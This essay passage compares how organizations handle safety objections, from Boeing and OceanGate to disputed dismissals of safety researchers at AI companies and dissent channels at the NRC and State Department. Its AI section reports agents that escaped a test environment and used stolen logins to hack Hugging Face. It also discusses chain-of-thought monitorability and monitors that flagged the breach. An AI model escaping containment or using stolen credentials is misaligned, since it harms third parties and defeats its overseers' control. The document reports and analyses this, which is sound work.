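Boeing's managers could usually find that the design met the requirements and carry on, so they rarely needed to question an objector's character. Hundreds of people had some authority to raise a problem, but few of them knew enough about MCAS to see the whole danger. In March 2016, for example, Boeing made MCAS more powerful. FAA test pilots knew about the change, but nobody had told the FAA staff responsible for pilot training. Within hours of Boeing's decision, those staff agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, which they might well have refused to do if they had known about the change.

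At OceanGate, Rush knew about nearly every objection and could ignore them all. He was chief executive, chief advocate of the design and often the pilot. A better hotline would not have helped if its reports went to him. The Maritime Executive's *USCG Report on Titan Cites Glaring Failures Calling Incident Preventable* lists proper corporate governance, a professional workplace culture and stronger regulation among the needs that investigators identified.

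These failures needed different remedies. Another layer of reviewers at Boeing might have spread responsibility even thinner. Boeing's representatives needed a direct line to the FAA, a duty to report dangers even when no rule had been broken, and pay that Boeing's managers did not control. OceanGate needed at least one competent person who could stop Titan from diving and whom Rush could not fire.

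An AI company can have both problems. Its employees test its models, much as Boeing's representatives checked Boeing's designs, but they test against rules the company wrote itself and usually owe no legal duty to a regulator. Its chief executive may also be able to overrule them.

### The objections that investigators never see

After an accident, investigators look for people who foresaw it, and in a large organization they nearly always find some. Nobody investigates safe flights to find out which earlier objections were mistaken, so the published cases are a very skewed sample of the objections that managers overruled.

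Suppose a manufacturer overrules 1,000 safety objections over several years, and ten of them concern flaws that later cause accidents. Investigators write ten reports, and in every one the objector was right. Yet only 1% of the overruled objections were followed by an accident. Someone who reads all ten reports still can't tell whether the figure is 1% or 50%. Even 1% could be far too high. If each accident kills 150 people, the manufacturer is accepting an average of 1.5 deaths every time it overrules someone.

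Knowing the outcome also distorts how people judge a decision. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a little-known nineteenth-century war and estimate how likely each of several outcomes had been. Those who had been told that a particular outcome occurred rated it as more likely than people who hadn't been told, and were mostly unaware that knowing it had influenced them. A 2015 email about a single sensor looks like a clear warning to anyone who knows about the two crashes, but when it was sent it was one of a great many questions about a new airliner.

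For this reason, documents from before an accident deserve more weight than memories collected after it. Boeing's survey, Pierson's first email and Lochridge's inspection report all date from before the accidents. Rush's motives and the mood of particular meetings are harder to establish, because the witnesses who described them already knew that five people had died.

A safe outcome doesn't prove that a manager was right either, as NASA learned after years of safe landings with damaged O-rings. A fairer test would need a record of every objection, including those that came to nothing. The FAA's expert panel made a similar recommendation when it told Boeing to document and track concerns that employees raise informally with their managers. Engineers from outside the project could then review a random sample of closed objections, without knowing what happened next, and judge whether each answer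 was reasonable given the evidence at the time. No company in either industry appears to have published such a review.

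## Dismissals and resignations over safety at AI companies

The public usually learns of a safety objection inside an AI company when the person who raised it leaves. These departures are another skewed sample, because an employee who gets a satisfactory answer has no reason to resign or post about it. The evidence is also thinner than for Challenger or the 737 MAX, because no official investigator appears to have published findings on any of these departures. Outsiders rely mostly on what the former employee and the company chose to disclose.

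### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. In April 2024 news broke that OpenAI had dismissed him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, which relays a report in The Information, describes Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had helped remove Altman the previous November. Silicon UK reported that OpenAI had investigated internally before dismissing the two men, but that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked.

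Aschenbrenner gave his side that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which Mowshowitz covers in *OpenAI #8*. In 2023 he had written an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop a foreign government from stealing its models or main research secrets. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to a couple of board members, and the company gave him a formal warning for doing so.

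The alleged leak involved a different document, which contained ideas about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to AGI. Aschenbrenner had given it to three outside researchers for comment. By his account, this was normal at OpenAI, and he had removed anything sensitive. When he asked what had been confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He also said OpenAI told him that the security memo was the reason it was dismissing him rather than warning him again.

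OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised "did not lead to his separation", and it disagreed with his description of its security. Nobody disputes that he shared a document, but the two sides disagree about whether it was confidential and whether the memo made the punishment harsher. Notes from the dismissal meeting might settle the second point. If his account is accurate, the warning is the most worrying part, because no outsider had received that memo, and a board can't oversee a company's security if employees get into trouble for raising concerns about it with directors.

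### Jan Leike and the departures of 2024

Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with Sutskever, posted "I resigned" in May 2024, immediately after Sutskever announced that he was leaving (Fortune, 2024). A few days later, Leike explained that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. He wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024).

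Altman publicly agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do, and said it was committed to doing it. The company broke up the Superalignment team and moved its work into other groups. Later that month the board created the Safety and Security Committee, with Altman among its first members, and Leike joined Anthropic. Because Leike resigned, his reasons for leaving are not in dispute. It is less clear what he asked for before resigning and what answers he got.

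By August 2024, around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within a few months, according to an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned that April. He told Fortune (2024) that there had been a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was appropriate to publish. He could not speak for everyone who had left, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions. People leave fast-growing companies for many reasons, so his estimate doesn't show how many left in protest.

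Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for AGI, left that October and explained his decision in an essay, *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. He wanted more independence and more freedom to publish. He also thought that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI, and that OpenAI's leaders would not find this controversial.

### The executive who opposed adult content

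The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president responsible for product policy, in January. She had opposed a planned feature that would let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. According to the Journal, she had told colleagues that it might harm users, and she doubted that OpenAI could keep it away from teenagers.

OpenAI said it had dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male coworker, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to the radio station KFGO. The company also said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

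OpenAI's stated reason for this dismissal, unlike its reasons for other disputed ones, does not concern the handling of information. An executive can be right about a product and still mistreat a colleague, but a company can also use a false or exaggerated complaint to remove a critic. The dates of the complaint and of her first objection would help distinguish these possibilities, as would knowing whether she had opposed the people who judged the complaint. None of this is public, and OpenAI would find it hard to publish the evidence without identifying the man who complained.

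That same week, a researcher resigned over OpenAI's plans for advertising in ChatGPT, and the company dissolved its seven-person mission alignment team. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, had publicly criticized OpenAI's subpoenas the previous October. He said the team's research was "wrapping up", and he stayed on as chief futurist, according to Tech Brew (2026). There is no public evidence that OpenAI dissolved the team to punish him for speaking out, although the two events made it look as if the company was pushing out its critics.

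### Jacob Coxon and leaders who agree

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026). He objected more to the race between companies, and Anthropic's part in it, than to any particular shortcut. Much less is public about what he proposed inside Anthropic before he left, or to whom.

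Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, backed the warning and put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, though he judged current models to be low-risk.

This kind of agreement about the danger is honest and better than attacking the dissenter, but it leaves the dissenter very little to argue against. Coxon and Anthropic's leading safety researcher already agreed about the size of the danger. They disagreed about whether Anthropic should keep building more powerful models. A leader can accept everything a dissenter has said about the risk and still justify carrying on by pointing to less careful rivals.

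Anthropic sold shares to the public two months later. It has changed little since Coxon's resignation and has not publicly credited any change to Coxon. Amodei promised in November to take as long as necessary over safety, and the company has said that it delayed the early training of one model to improve security. The resignation may have influenced these choices, but outsiders cannot know.

Altman had answered Leike in much the same way in 2024, and Brundage expected OpenAI's leaders to agree with him too. A dissenter who hears "you're right" should probably ask what result would make the company stop, who would decide whether that result had occurred, and by what date the company will act differently. A leader who can't answer these questions hasn't accepted the dissenter's objection, even though they agree with the worry behind it.

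David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October. Robinson called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. The criticism matters because outsiders rely on those reports, and their lead writer would know a lot about what went into them. But "broken" could describe anything from rushed deadlines to suppressed findings, which call for different responses. It would help to know whether Robinson thinks any published report was misleading.

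### Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni

The dispute with the most evidence on both sides began with a security failure that OpenAI revealed in July 2026. A large group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen logins to hack Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

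Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR. Mikita Balesni, who had helped found the evaluation company Apollo Research, also worked on the investigation. Jasmine Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

Korbak and Balesni worked on monitorability, which is how well people can follow what a model is doing by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. An October 8 letter by Korbak and colleagues said that he had been looking for the cause of a drop in monitorability in the Astra models, while Balesni was trying to get several companies to commit to preserving monitorability. Wang had coined the term "pacing", which the organizers of the petition *Pacing the Frontier* adopted. The petition's signatories included 394 people who worked at OpenAI.

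Others at OpenAI held similar opinions. In the same letter, the three quoted Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, calling monitorability "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". They did not describe a particular decision that managers punished them for opposing. Their claim of retaliation is therefore harder to test, because an investigator would have no dated objection to compare with the date of the first complaint against them.

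The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on October 1. OpenAI said at the time that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The three have since given quite different accounts of their dismissals.

Korbak said that OpenAI told him orally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. The head of safety said the company no longer trusted Korbak, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The three added in the letter that OpenAI was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation during the work, and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood.

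Wang said OpenAI told her it had dismissed her for opening an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and IT failed to remove it when she no longer needed it and asked them to. She said the executive's messages appeared alongside her own, and that when she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again. OpenAI may well know of something else, but if it dismissed her for this alone, it has given its staff a strong reason not to report their own mistakes.

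Balesni wrote that he believed the three had been "fired for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". The letter does not state what reason OpenAI gave him. It defends his contacts with people at other companies on the grounds that he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything, checked with his managers along the way, and discussed the work with board members and senior executives. The three also mentioned a rumor about a shared board-level memo, which they said nobody at OpenAI had ever raised with them.

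OpenAI responded on October 9 that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It called the matter a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but it did not specify them or connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. This account conflicts with what Korbak says he heard in person. Nobody put the reason in writing, so the public has only his word and the company's.

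According to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026), OpenAI dismissed the three researchers after checking their personal phones and finding that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety organization Redwood Research. The company suspected that someone had leaked model designs to an outside expert, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). The three say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) describes the researchers as having fought to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them.

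OpenAI also had an ordinary reason to worry about leaks. Free Press Journal reports that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. A company would probably tighten its rules after such an arrest, whatever it thought of its safety researchers, but the arrest is not evidence against any of the three.

### What followed the October dismissals

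On October 29, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman. They asked him to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep the company's pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. They also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else who raised safety concerns or talked to outside safety groups. They set a deadline of November 13, but a letter from individual members, unlike a subpoena, does not compel an answer.

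Citing The New York Times, the members also wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Casar asked OpenAI about its security that summer, and the company did not mention these warnings in its August 31 reply.

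There is some evidence that the two employees were right. According to Constantin, OpenAI said on the day of the lawmakers' letter that when it replayed the incident with its new monitors, they flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. The engineers who built those monitors already knew what kind of attack to look for, so the replay doesn't prove that better monitoring would have caught the breach in July, but it does suggest that the warning deserved a better response than a reminder of the schedule.

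Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR, but it has not. In November the company announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. None of the three people dismissed appears to have sued.

They also feared for the people still at OpenAI, writing that the company's messages about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and to work as they had before. Wang wrote more bluntly that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next, without being told why". These are the impressions of people with a grievance, though they presumably still have friends at the company. OpenAI could check by comparing how many concerns its staff raised, and how often they consulted outside experts, in the months before and after October, and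 an anonymous survey would also help.

Dismissals can have a chilling effect whatever the company's motives. Even if OpenAI had excellent grounds for all three dismissals, its employees would still have seen three safety researchers lose their jobs within days, with no explanation of what they had done beyond "sensitive information". Cautious employees who don't know what is prohibited will avoid much that is allowed, and may stop having conversations that the company wants.

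### When the job requires sharing secrets

Aschenbrenner, Korbak and Balesni gave much the same defense: they said they had talked to outsiders as part of their safety work, had been careful about what they shared, and had done so at a time when OpenAI accepted this kind of sharing. The defense is plausible because this work is almost impossible without sharing some information. For example, METR can't investigate a break-in without being told how the test was set up, and researchers at rival companies have to discuss roughly what a kind of model design is before the companies can agree to avoid it.

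Confidentiality rules are still legitimate. A model's design can be worth a great deal to a competitor, and a description of a weak safeguard can help an attacker. If every safety researcher could decide alone what counted as secret, the company would not really have a rule. But an employee can break a sensible rule in good faith while doing useful work. For example, a researcher who removes the name of a new technique but leaves in a graph of its results may not realize that an expert could work out the technique from the graph.

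A rule like this is also a convenient pretext. People who talk to outsiders every week will eventually say something that violates a strict reading of the policy. If a company searches a critic's messages for long enough, it will probably find a violation, and the violation may be real. So it matters why the company began searching as well as what it found.

Counting dismissals doesn't settle whether a company retaliated against its safety researchers. Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers, 40% of whom regularly talk to outside experts, and 900 other employees, 5% of whom do. That is 40 safety researchers and 45 others. If the company enforces its rule on these conversations evenly and catches the same share of each group, nearly half of the people it dismisses will be safety researchers, although they are only a tenth of the staff. An outsider might take this as proof of retaliation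 when there was none, but employees would still be right that the rule fell much more heavily on safety work.

As in any disputed dismissal, an investigator would compare the employee's treatment with that of colleagues who did the same thing, including those who used disappearing messages with outsiders. The investigator would also need the shared material, any messages showing that managers approved or knew about the contact, and a record of what prompted the investigation. Another relevant fact is whether anyone had told the employee how the rule applied to work with outside evaluators.

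OpenAI holds nearly all of this evidence. It may have decent reasons not to publish it, including other employees' privacy and the risk of revealing the secrets it wants to protect. Its former employees can't easily publish their side either, since quoting the shared material to show that it was harmless could be a further breach. People use disappearing messages both to protect themselves from hackers and to hide leaks, and once the messages are gone, neither side can use them to show whether there was a leak.

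An independent reviewer could get around much of this by reading the file in confidence and publishing only a conclusion. OpenAI did something similar when it hired a law firm to review the board's removal of Altman in 2023. The firm's full report stayed private, so a reviewer of these dismissals would need advance permission to publish a finding the company might not like.

It would be better to settle the boundary before anyone crosses it. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how its employees may work with outside safety organizations. A useful policy would name the approved organizations and the kinds of material that staff may discuss with them, and provide a channel that keeps a record. It would also name somebody who can rule on a doubtful case within a day, because in an investigation like the Hugging Face one, a researcher can't wait two weeks to find out whether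 a graph is secret. The policy would also protect the company, because an employee who bypassed an easy, approved channel would have a much weaker defense than Korbak has.

### Whether worried employees should leave

On October 8, 2026, the day the three published their letter, Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, told safety-minded staff to leave the companies that build the most advanced models (*If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*).

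There are good reasons to resign. A respected safety researcher makes a company more credible with governments, customers and recruits, so one who believes the company's whole course is too dangerous may be helping it continue. Former employees can usually speak and publish more freely, which was one of Brundage's reasons for leaving. Coxon's experience also supports resigning, because if leaders already accept that the danger is grave and carry on, another year of internal memos may not add much.

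One reason to stay is that employees can see things outsiders can't. METR depended on people like Korbak who knew the systems and wanted the investigation to succeed. If everyone like him resigns, the company will give those jobs to people who worry less, which is the loss of voice that Hirschman described. A warning that managers reject can still matter later. The two employees who complained about monitoring did not get what they wanted, but their complaint allowed members of Congress to ask OpenAI about the issue months later.

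Leike left OpenAI but urged his former colleagues to change its culture, and told them he was counting on them. Korbak and colleagues likewise asked theirs to keep holding the company to its mission.

The argument for leaving is strongest for an engineer who makes models more powerful, because that work contributes directly to the danger. It is weaker for someone whose tests for dangerous abilities can delay a model's release. That person could ask which decisions in the past year would have gone differently without them. Someone who can't name any has reason to suspect that they are staying for the salary, the shares or their friends.

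Where people go after leaving also matters. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI largely over safety and then started another frontier company, which Coxon has now left with similar worries. Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. Such moves may improve the company people join, but they don't reduce the number of companies in the race. Bengio's advice avoids this problem because it applies to Anthropic as much as to OpenAI.

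The departures since 2024 have mostly been individual, and OpenAI and Anthropic could replace each person and continue. A group has more leverage, especially before it leaves. In November 2023 more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to resign together, and the board gave way within days. Because the threat worked, they kept their jobs, their access and their ability to object again. Safety staff could in principle make a similar threat over a training run or a release, but they would first have to agree on a demand, which would be hard for insiders as divided as those who spoke to Mills.

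## Formal dissent channels in US government agencies

Several US government agencies have a formal channel through which staff can dispute a decision in writing, so they can get an answer from management without threatening to resign or accusing anyone of misconduct. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, examined the channels at six agencies in 2020. Its report, *Stifling Dissent*, distinguishes channels that only report a disagreement to leaders from channels that try to resolve it. The State Department's Dissent Channel reports disagreements, mostly about policy. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where most disputes are technical, investigates them and reaches a decision, as does NASA.

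### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Differing Professional Opinion process

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants. In 1980, a year after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, it created a procedure for filing a differing professional opinion (DPO), a written objection to a position the agency has already adopted. Staff who disagree with a draft use a separate procedure called non-concurrence.

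Employees should normally try to settle the matter with managers first. If that fails, the current directive from the NRC (2023) sets out these steps:

1. The employee sends a form to a program manager in the Office of Enforcement. It describes the disputed position, the objection and the likely consequences if the agency does nothing. An employee who wants to stay unnamed can file through a manager who acts as a surrogate.
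2. The program manager has ten business days to check that the issue qualifies, and can spend another ten trying to settle it by discussion.
3. The agency has ten days to appoint a panel, normally of three people, including one from the employee's own list of nominees. The chair usually comes from another office and can't be the employee's boss or that boss's boss.
4. The panel agrees a summary of the issues with the employee and has 75 days to report.
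5. A senior manager, usually the head of the office whose position is in dispute, has 30 days to issue a written decision with reasons. The panel's advice is not binding.
6. The employee can appeal to the agency's top staff official or, for some offices, to the commissioners. Contractors can file a DPO but can't appeal.
7. If the employee wishes, managers consider publishing the case file, which includes the objection, the panel's report and the decision. They can redact it or refuse.

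The directive also requires the panel to ignore the employee's qualifications and possible motives, which is a sensible way to keep an objection from becoming a question of whether the employee fits in. The process is weaker in that the person who decides often runs the office that took the disputed position, so the appeal is important. A special review panel at the NRC (2002) recommended adding an appeal and taking steps to reduce fear of retaliation.

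Delay is a bigger problem. The agency's targets allow a total of 135 business days, or 27 weeks, for a first decision and another 15 weeks for an appeal. The agency can extend these targets.

In *NRC's Decision Making* (2017), David Lochbaum, who followed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, describes a case in which a decision on a differing professional opinion (DPO) could come too late. One of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona. The license allowed the reactor to run for ten days with only one. The owner asked for 21 days and then 62, the NRC agreed, and at least one employee filed a DPO. Under the present time limits, a decision could arrive about four months after a 62-day permission had run out, when it might still change how the agency handled later generator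 failures.

The directive does allow faster reviews, and it instructs senior officials to act on any objection that seems to involve an immediate danger to the public. Staff can also catch a problem earlier through non-concurrence. But in 2018 a manager with a "compelling reason" could still sign a disputed draft before anyone had finished evaluating the objection. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal NRC review, recommended that the manager consult the Office of Enforcement before signing.

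### How often NRC staff use it, and what they fear

Few people use either procedure. Charts in NRC's *Raising a Differing View in an Innovative Environment* show at most ten DPOs and 25 non-concurrences in any year, at an agency of around 3,000 people. Some former officials told POGO that staff may file rarely because they are comfortable dissenting informally, but fear or a belief that filing is useless would also keep the numbers low.

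The NRC does not appear to have published how many DPOs changed a decision. Harrison's interviewees widely agreed that the agency would keep both procedures even if they never changed a decision, because it valued giving staff a formal way to speak and get a response. That is a decent reason to respond to staff, but an agency that keeps the procedures for that reason may not work very hard to find out whether its responses are right.

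Harrison also collected more than 400 concerns about the two procedures. People who had filed objections worried mostly about whether the process worked, while the managers who decided them worried mostly about how much staff time it took. He recommended quicker reviews for minor or repeated issues, and the 2023 directive allows smaller panels. These changes save time, but someone has to judge at the start which objections are minor, and a mistake could cause a serious warning to be overlooked.

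Evidence about career harm is incomplete. After staff surveys in 2015, including one for its inspector general, the NRC commissioned an internal study of reprisal. Renee Pedersen, who had managed both dissent procedures for years, wrote it shortly before retiring. The study, released in NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), concluded that perceptions of reprisal might stop employees from raising concerns. It did not find conclusive evidence that reprisal was pervasive or that the agency had a "chilled work environment".

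Lochbaum, who had requested the study, drew a harsher conclusion in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (2018). The disagreement is partly about definitions. The NRC's 2023 directive counts a reasonable perception that managers suppress or punish dissent as a chilling effect, whether or not they do.

People who have filed an objection are best placed to describe the risk. The study surveyed some of them, but the NRC redacted their response rates and answers because the group was so small that readers might have identified individuals. Any organization with a rarely used channel will have this problem, but it could combine several years of answers or let an outside reviewer read them in confidence.

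### The State Department's Dissent Channel

In 1970, after dozens of American diplomats signed a letter against the invasion of Cambodia, President Richard Nixon demanded that a senior State Department official fire them. The department did not fire them, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2023). In February 1971, it told officers they could submit dissenting statements "without fear of pressure or penalty".

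The State Department wanted to hear more from its staff about the Vietnam War and to reduce leaks. Its Open Forum, a group in which staff debated policy, complained that nobody had to act on a dissent. In April 1972 the department made the Policy Planning Staff, which advises the Secretary of State on strategy, responsible for acting on dissents.

The State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998) rules allow any employee who is a US citizen, at home or abroad, to send a dissent message. The Policy Planning Staff must acknowledge the message within two working days and give a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017). The rules forbid reprisal, and anyone who retaliates or reveals a message to people not entitled to see it can face discipline. The channel has no expert panel and no formal appeal.

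The State Department doesn't publish Dissent Channel messages or regular figures on their use. Press reports have usually put the number at about four or five a year. According to the Congressional Research Service, the few messages that have become public suggest that they rarely change foreign policy. In 1971, Archer Blood, the consul general in Dacca, and 20 of his staff sent a famous early message condemning American silence about the Pakistani army's killings in what is now Bangladesh. The Nixon administration kept its policy and removed Blood from his post.

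In January 2017, about 1,000 State Department employees signed a message opposing President Donald Trump's ban on travel from seven mostly Muslim countries. They argued that it would alienate allies without making the United States safer. Sean Spicer, the White House press secretary, responded that they should "get with the program or they can go". His remark badly undercut the department's promise to protect dissenters, though it did not amount to retaliation against any one person. Courts blocked the ban within days, and the administration rewrote it twice before the Supreme Court upheld the third version in 2018. No public evidence suggests that the message influenced the rulings or the revisions.

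The Kabul message of July 13, 2021 is harder to judge. Twenty-three employees at the US embassy warned that Afghanistan's government could collapse soon after American troops left at the end of August, and urged faster preparations for an evacuation. The next day the Biden administration announced evacuation flights for Afghans who had worked for the United States, but planning for them had begun earlier. Secretary of State Antony Blinken later told Congress that he had read and answered the message, that some of its recommendations were already under way, and that it had not predicted a collapse before the troops left.

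Kabul fell on August 15, 23 working days after the embassy staff sent their message. The channel's rules would have allowed a substantive reply as late as August 24, even under the shorter deadline of 30 working days. The message apparently got quick attention because Blinken chose to give it.

Some dissents have succeeded. In 2013 the diplomat David Holmes wrote that overlapping offices were confusing American policy on Afghanistan and Pakistan. The diplomats' professional association later gave him an award, crediting his message with leading the State Department to reassess its approach. The Foreign Service Journal reports that other recent dissents have led to new policies, but outsiders can't check this because those messages are still classified. The journal also says that the Secretary reads every message. However, the association's president told POGO that Holmes's message was so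 good that it "went all the way to the secretary of state", which suggests that not every message does.

### The EPA's declaration of dissent and the two channels since 2025

On June 30, 2025, staff of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a "Declaration of Dissent" accusing the Trump administration of undermining the agency's mission. About 270 people, including former employees, signed it as private citizens, according to a letter from Senator Van Hollen's office (2026).

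Two days later, an EPA employment lawyer advised colleagues that the signers' speech was probably protected, but the agency acted against them the next day, according to *Blockbuster New Documents Show EPA Employees Should Never Have Been Fired* (2026) by Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER). PEER represents some of the dismissed staff, but the lawyer's email is the agency's own document. *Senate Democrats demand EPA rehire dissent letter signers* (Bogardus, 2026) reported that the EPA put close to 150 people on leave and investigated them. The agency said it would not tolerate career staff unlawfully undermining the administration's agenda.

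The EPA later dismissed around 15 signers of the dissent letter, seven of them in their probationary first year (Government Executive, *EPA workers fired over dissent letter appeal to MSPB*, 2025). Many others faced suspension. The EPA reportedly said it singled out the people it dismissed because they had "public-facing" roles. Six of them appealed in December 2025 to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' cases. Seven sued in July 2026, alleging that the agency had picked them because they had weaker job protection (Wagner, *Fired EPA dissenters sue for reinstatement, alleging First Amendment violations*, 2026). The EPA's union sued that September, claiming that management had ended its contract partly to make it easier to discipline the signers (Wagner, *EPA union sues management over contract termination*, 2026). As of early December 2026, there appears to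 have been no ruling on the dismissals.

Staff who signed similar letters at other agencies fared much better. PEER reports that NASA and the National Science Foundation disciplined none of the signers. The Federal Emergency Management Agency put more than a dozen signers on paid leave for eight months and then reinstated them. These differences suggest that the treatment of signers depended heavily on who ran the agency.

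The EPA signers chose a public letter, so their treatment does not directly show what happens to people who use an internal channel. Still, a government scientist deciding whether to file an internal objection will surely remember it. The law may not offer much reassurance either, because the federal office that handles whistleblower complaints told POGO that nobody had tested whether the whistleblower statute covers using a dissent channel.

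Both older channels seem to have survived. In April 2025 the State Department (2025) marked its manual's entry on the Policy Planning Staff, the office responsible for its internal dissent channel, as "currently under review". A May 2026 copy of another part of the manual still referred to the channel. So the channel still exists officially, but it is unclear how well the office is answering messages. A third channel, at the US Agency for International Development, ended when the administration dismantled the agency in 2025.

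The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) describes a June 2025 workshop where former commissioners, managers and staff discussed how to improve the DPO process. The NRC is now rewriting many of its safety rules under an executive order. In September 2026 two senior Democrats in Congress asked the agency for every DPO and non-concurrence about the rewrite, along with management's replies. Their letter, on the Senate Appropriations Committee's website (2026), covers 27 rulemakings, including one that would drop the requirement to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable. They could make such a precise request because the NRC's procedures leave a written file.

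### Design features that matter

An organization that wants its own channel can take six features from these two, though neither has all of them in a strong form:

1. A guaranteed reader who can change the decision. A desk officer quoted in the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Dissent in the Foreign Service* admitted to not reading embassies' cables when busy. Memos that required a policymaker to tick yes or no got attention. An objection should therefore ask for a specific decision.
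2. A deadline that falls before the decision takes effect. A fixed number of weeks can be too long for a broken generator and too short for a dispute about radiation limits. An AI company might release a new model in less time than a DPO takes.
3. A written answer with reasons. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a manager who rejects a reviewer's recommendation to explain why in a memo, according to Harrison. Someone else can then check whether the answer addressed the evidence.
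4. A reviewer outside the chain of command. NRC panels meet this standard fairly well. The State Department's Policy Planning Staff is outside most dissenters' own bureaus, but it works for the Secretary whose policy they may be opposing.
5. An appeal to someone who did not make the original decision. This matters most where, as at the NRC, a manager can reject the independent panel's advice.
6. Publication, at least of a summary. Harrison reports that the FDA's staff survey results improved after it made differing opinions much more visible.

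Publishing dissents can make them less candid. When a House committee subpoenaed the Kabul message in 2023, Blinken resisted, arguing that diplomats would write less frankly if they expected Congress to read their dissents. He eventually let members read it with the names removed. That was a reasonable compromise, but in a small team the argument alone may reveal who wrote it.

A 2013 study for the NRC, which POGO cites, found that leaders' commitment was arguably more important than any procedure. This is a problem for anyone designing a dissent channel, because staff need it most when their leaders don't want to hear from them. Written deadlines and outside reviewers help then because an employee can point to a specific rule a manager has broken.

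### Whether a channel merely absorbs dissent

Elizabeth Shackelford, a former diplomat, compared the State Department's Dissent Channel to a shredder. The department created the channel partly to stop leaks, which gives her criticism some support. An employee who uses the channel may wait six months for a refusal and not talk to the press during that time. Managers can also cite the channel as proof that they listen. POGO found few public cases in which any of the six agencies' channels had changed a policy.

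But we should expect few successes from channels that receive so few messages. Suppose the NRC gets ten DPOs a year and two of them are right. A perfect process would then change only two decisions a year, and an outsider who hears about only some of the cases would struggle to distinguish it from a useless process that changes none. The agency could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how many objections led to a full change, a partial change or no change, and how many answers came in time to matter.

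The Kabul message did not prevent a chaotic evacuation, but it was useful to Congress later, as was the early warning about monitoring at OpenAI. The message gave members a dated record of what embassy staff had warned about, and Blinken had to explain how he responded to it. An employee who raises the same concern in a meeting usually leaves no such record.

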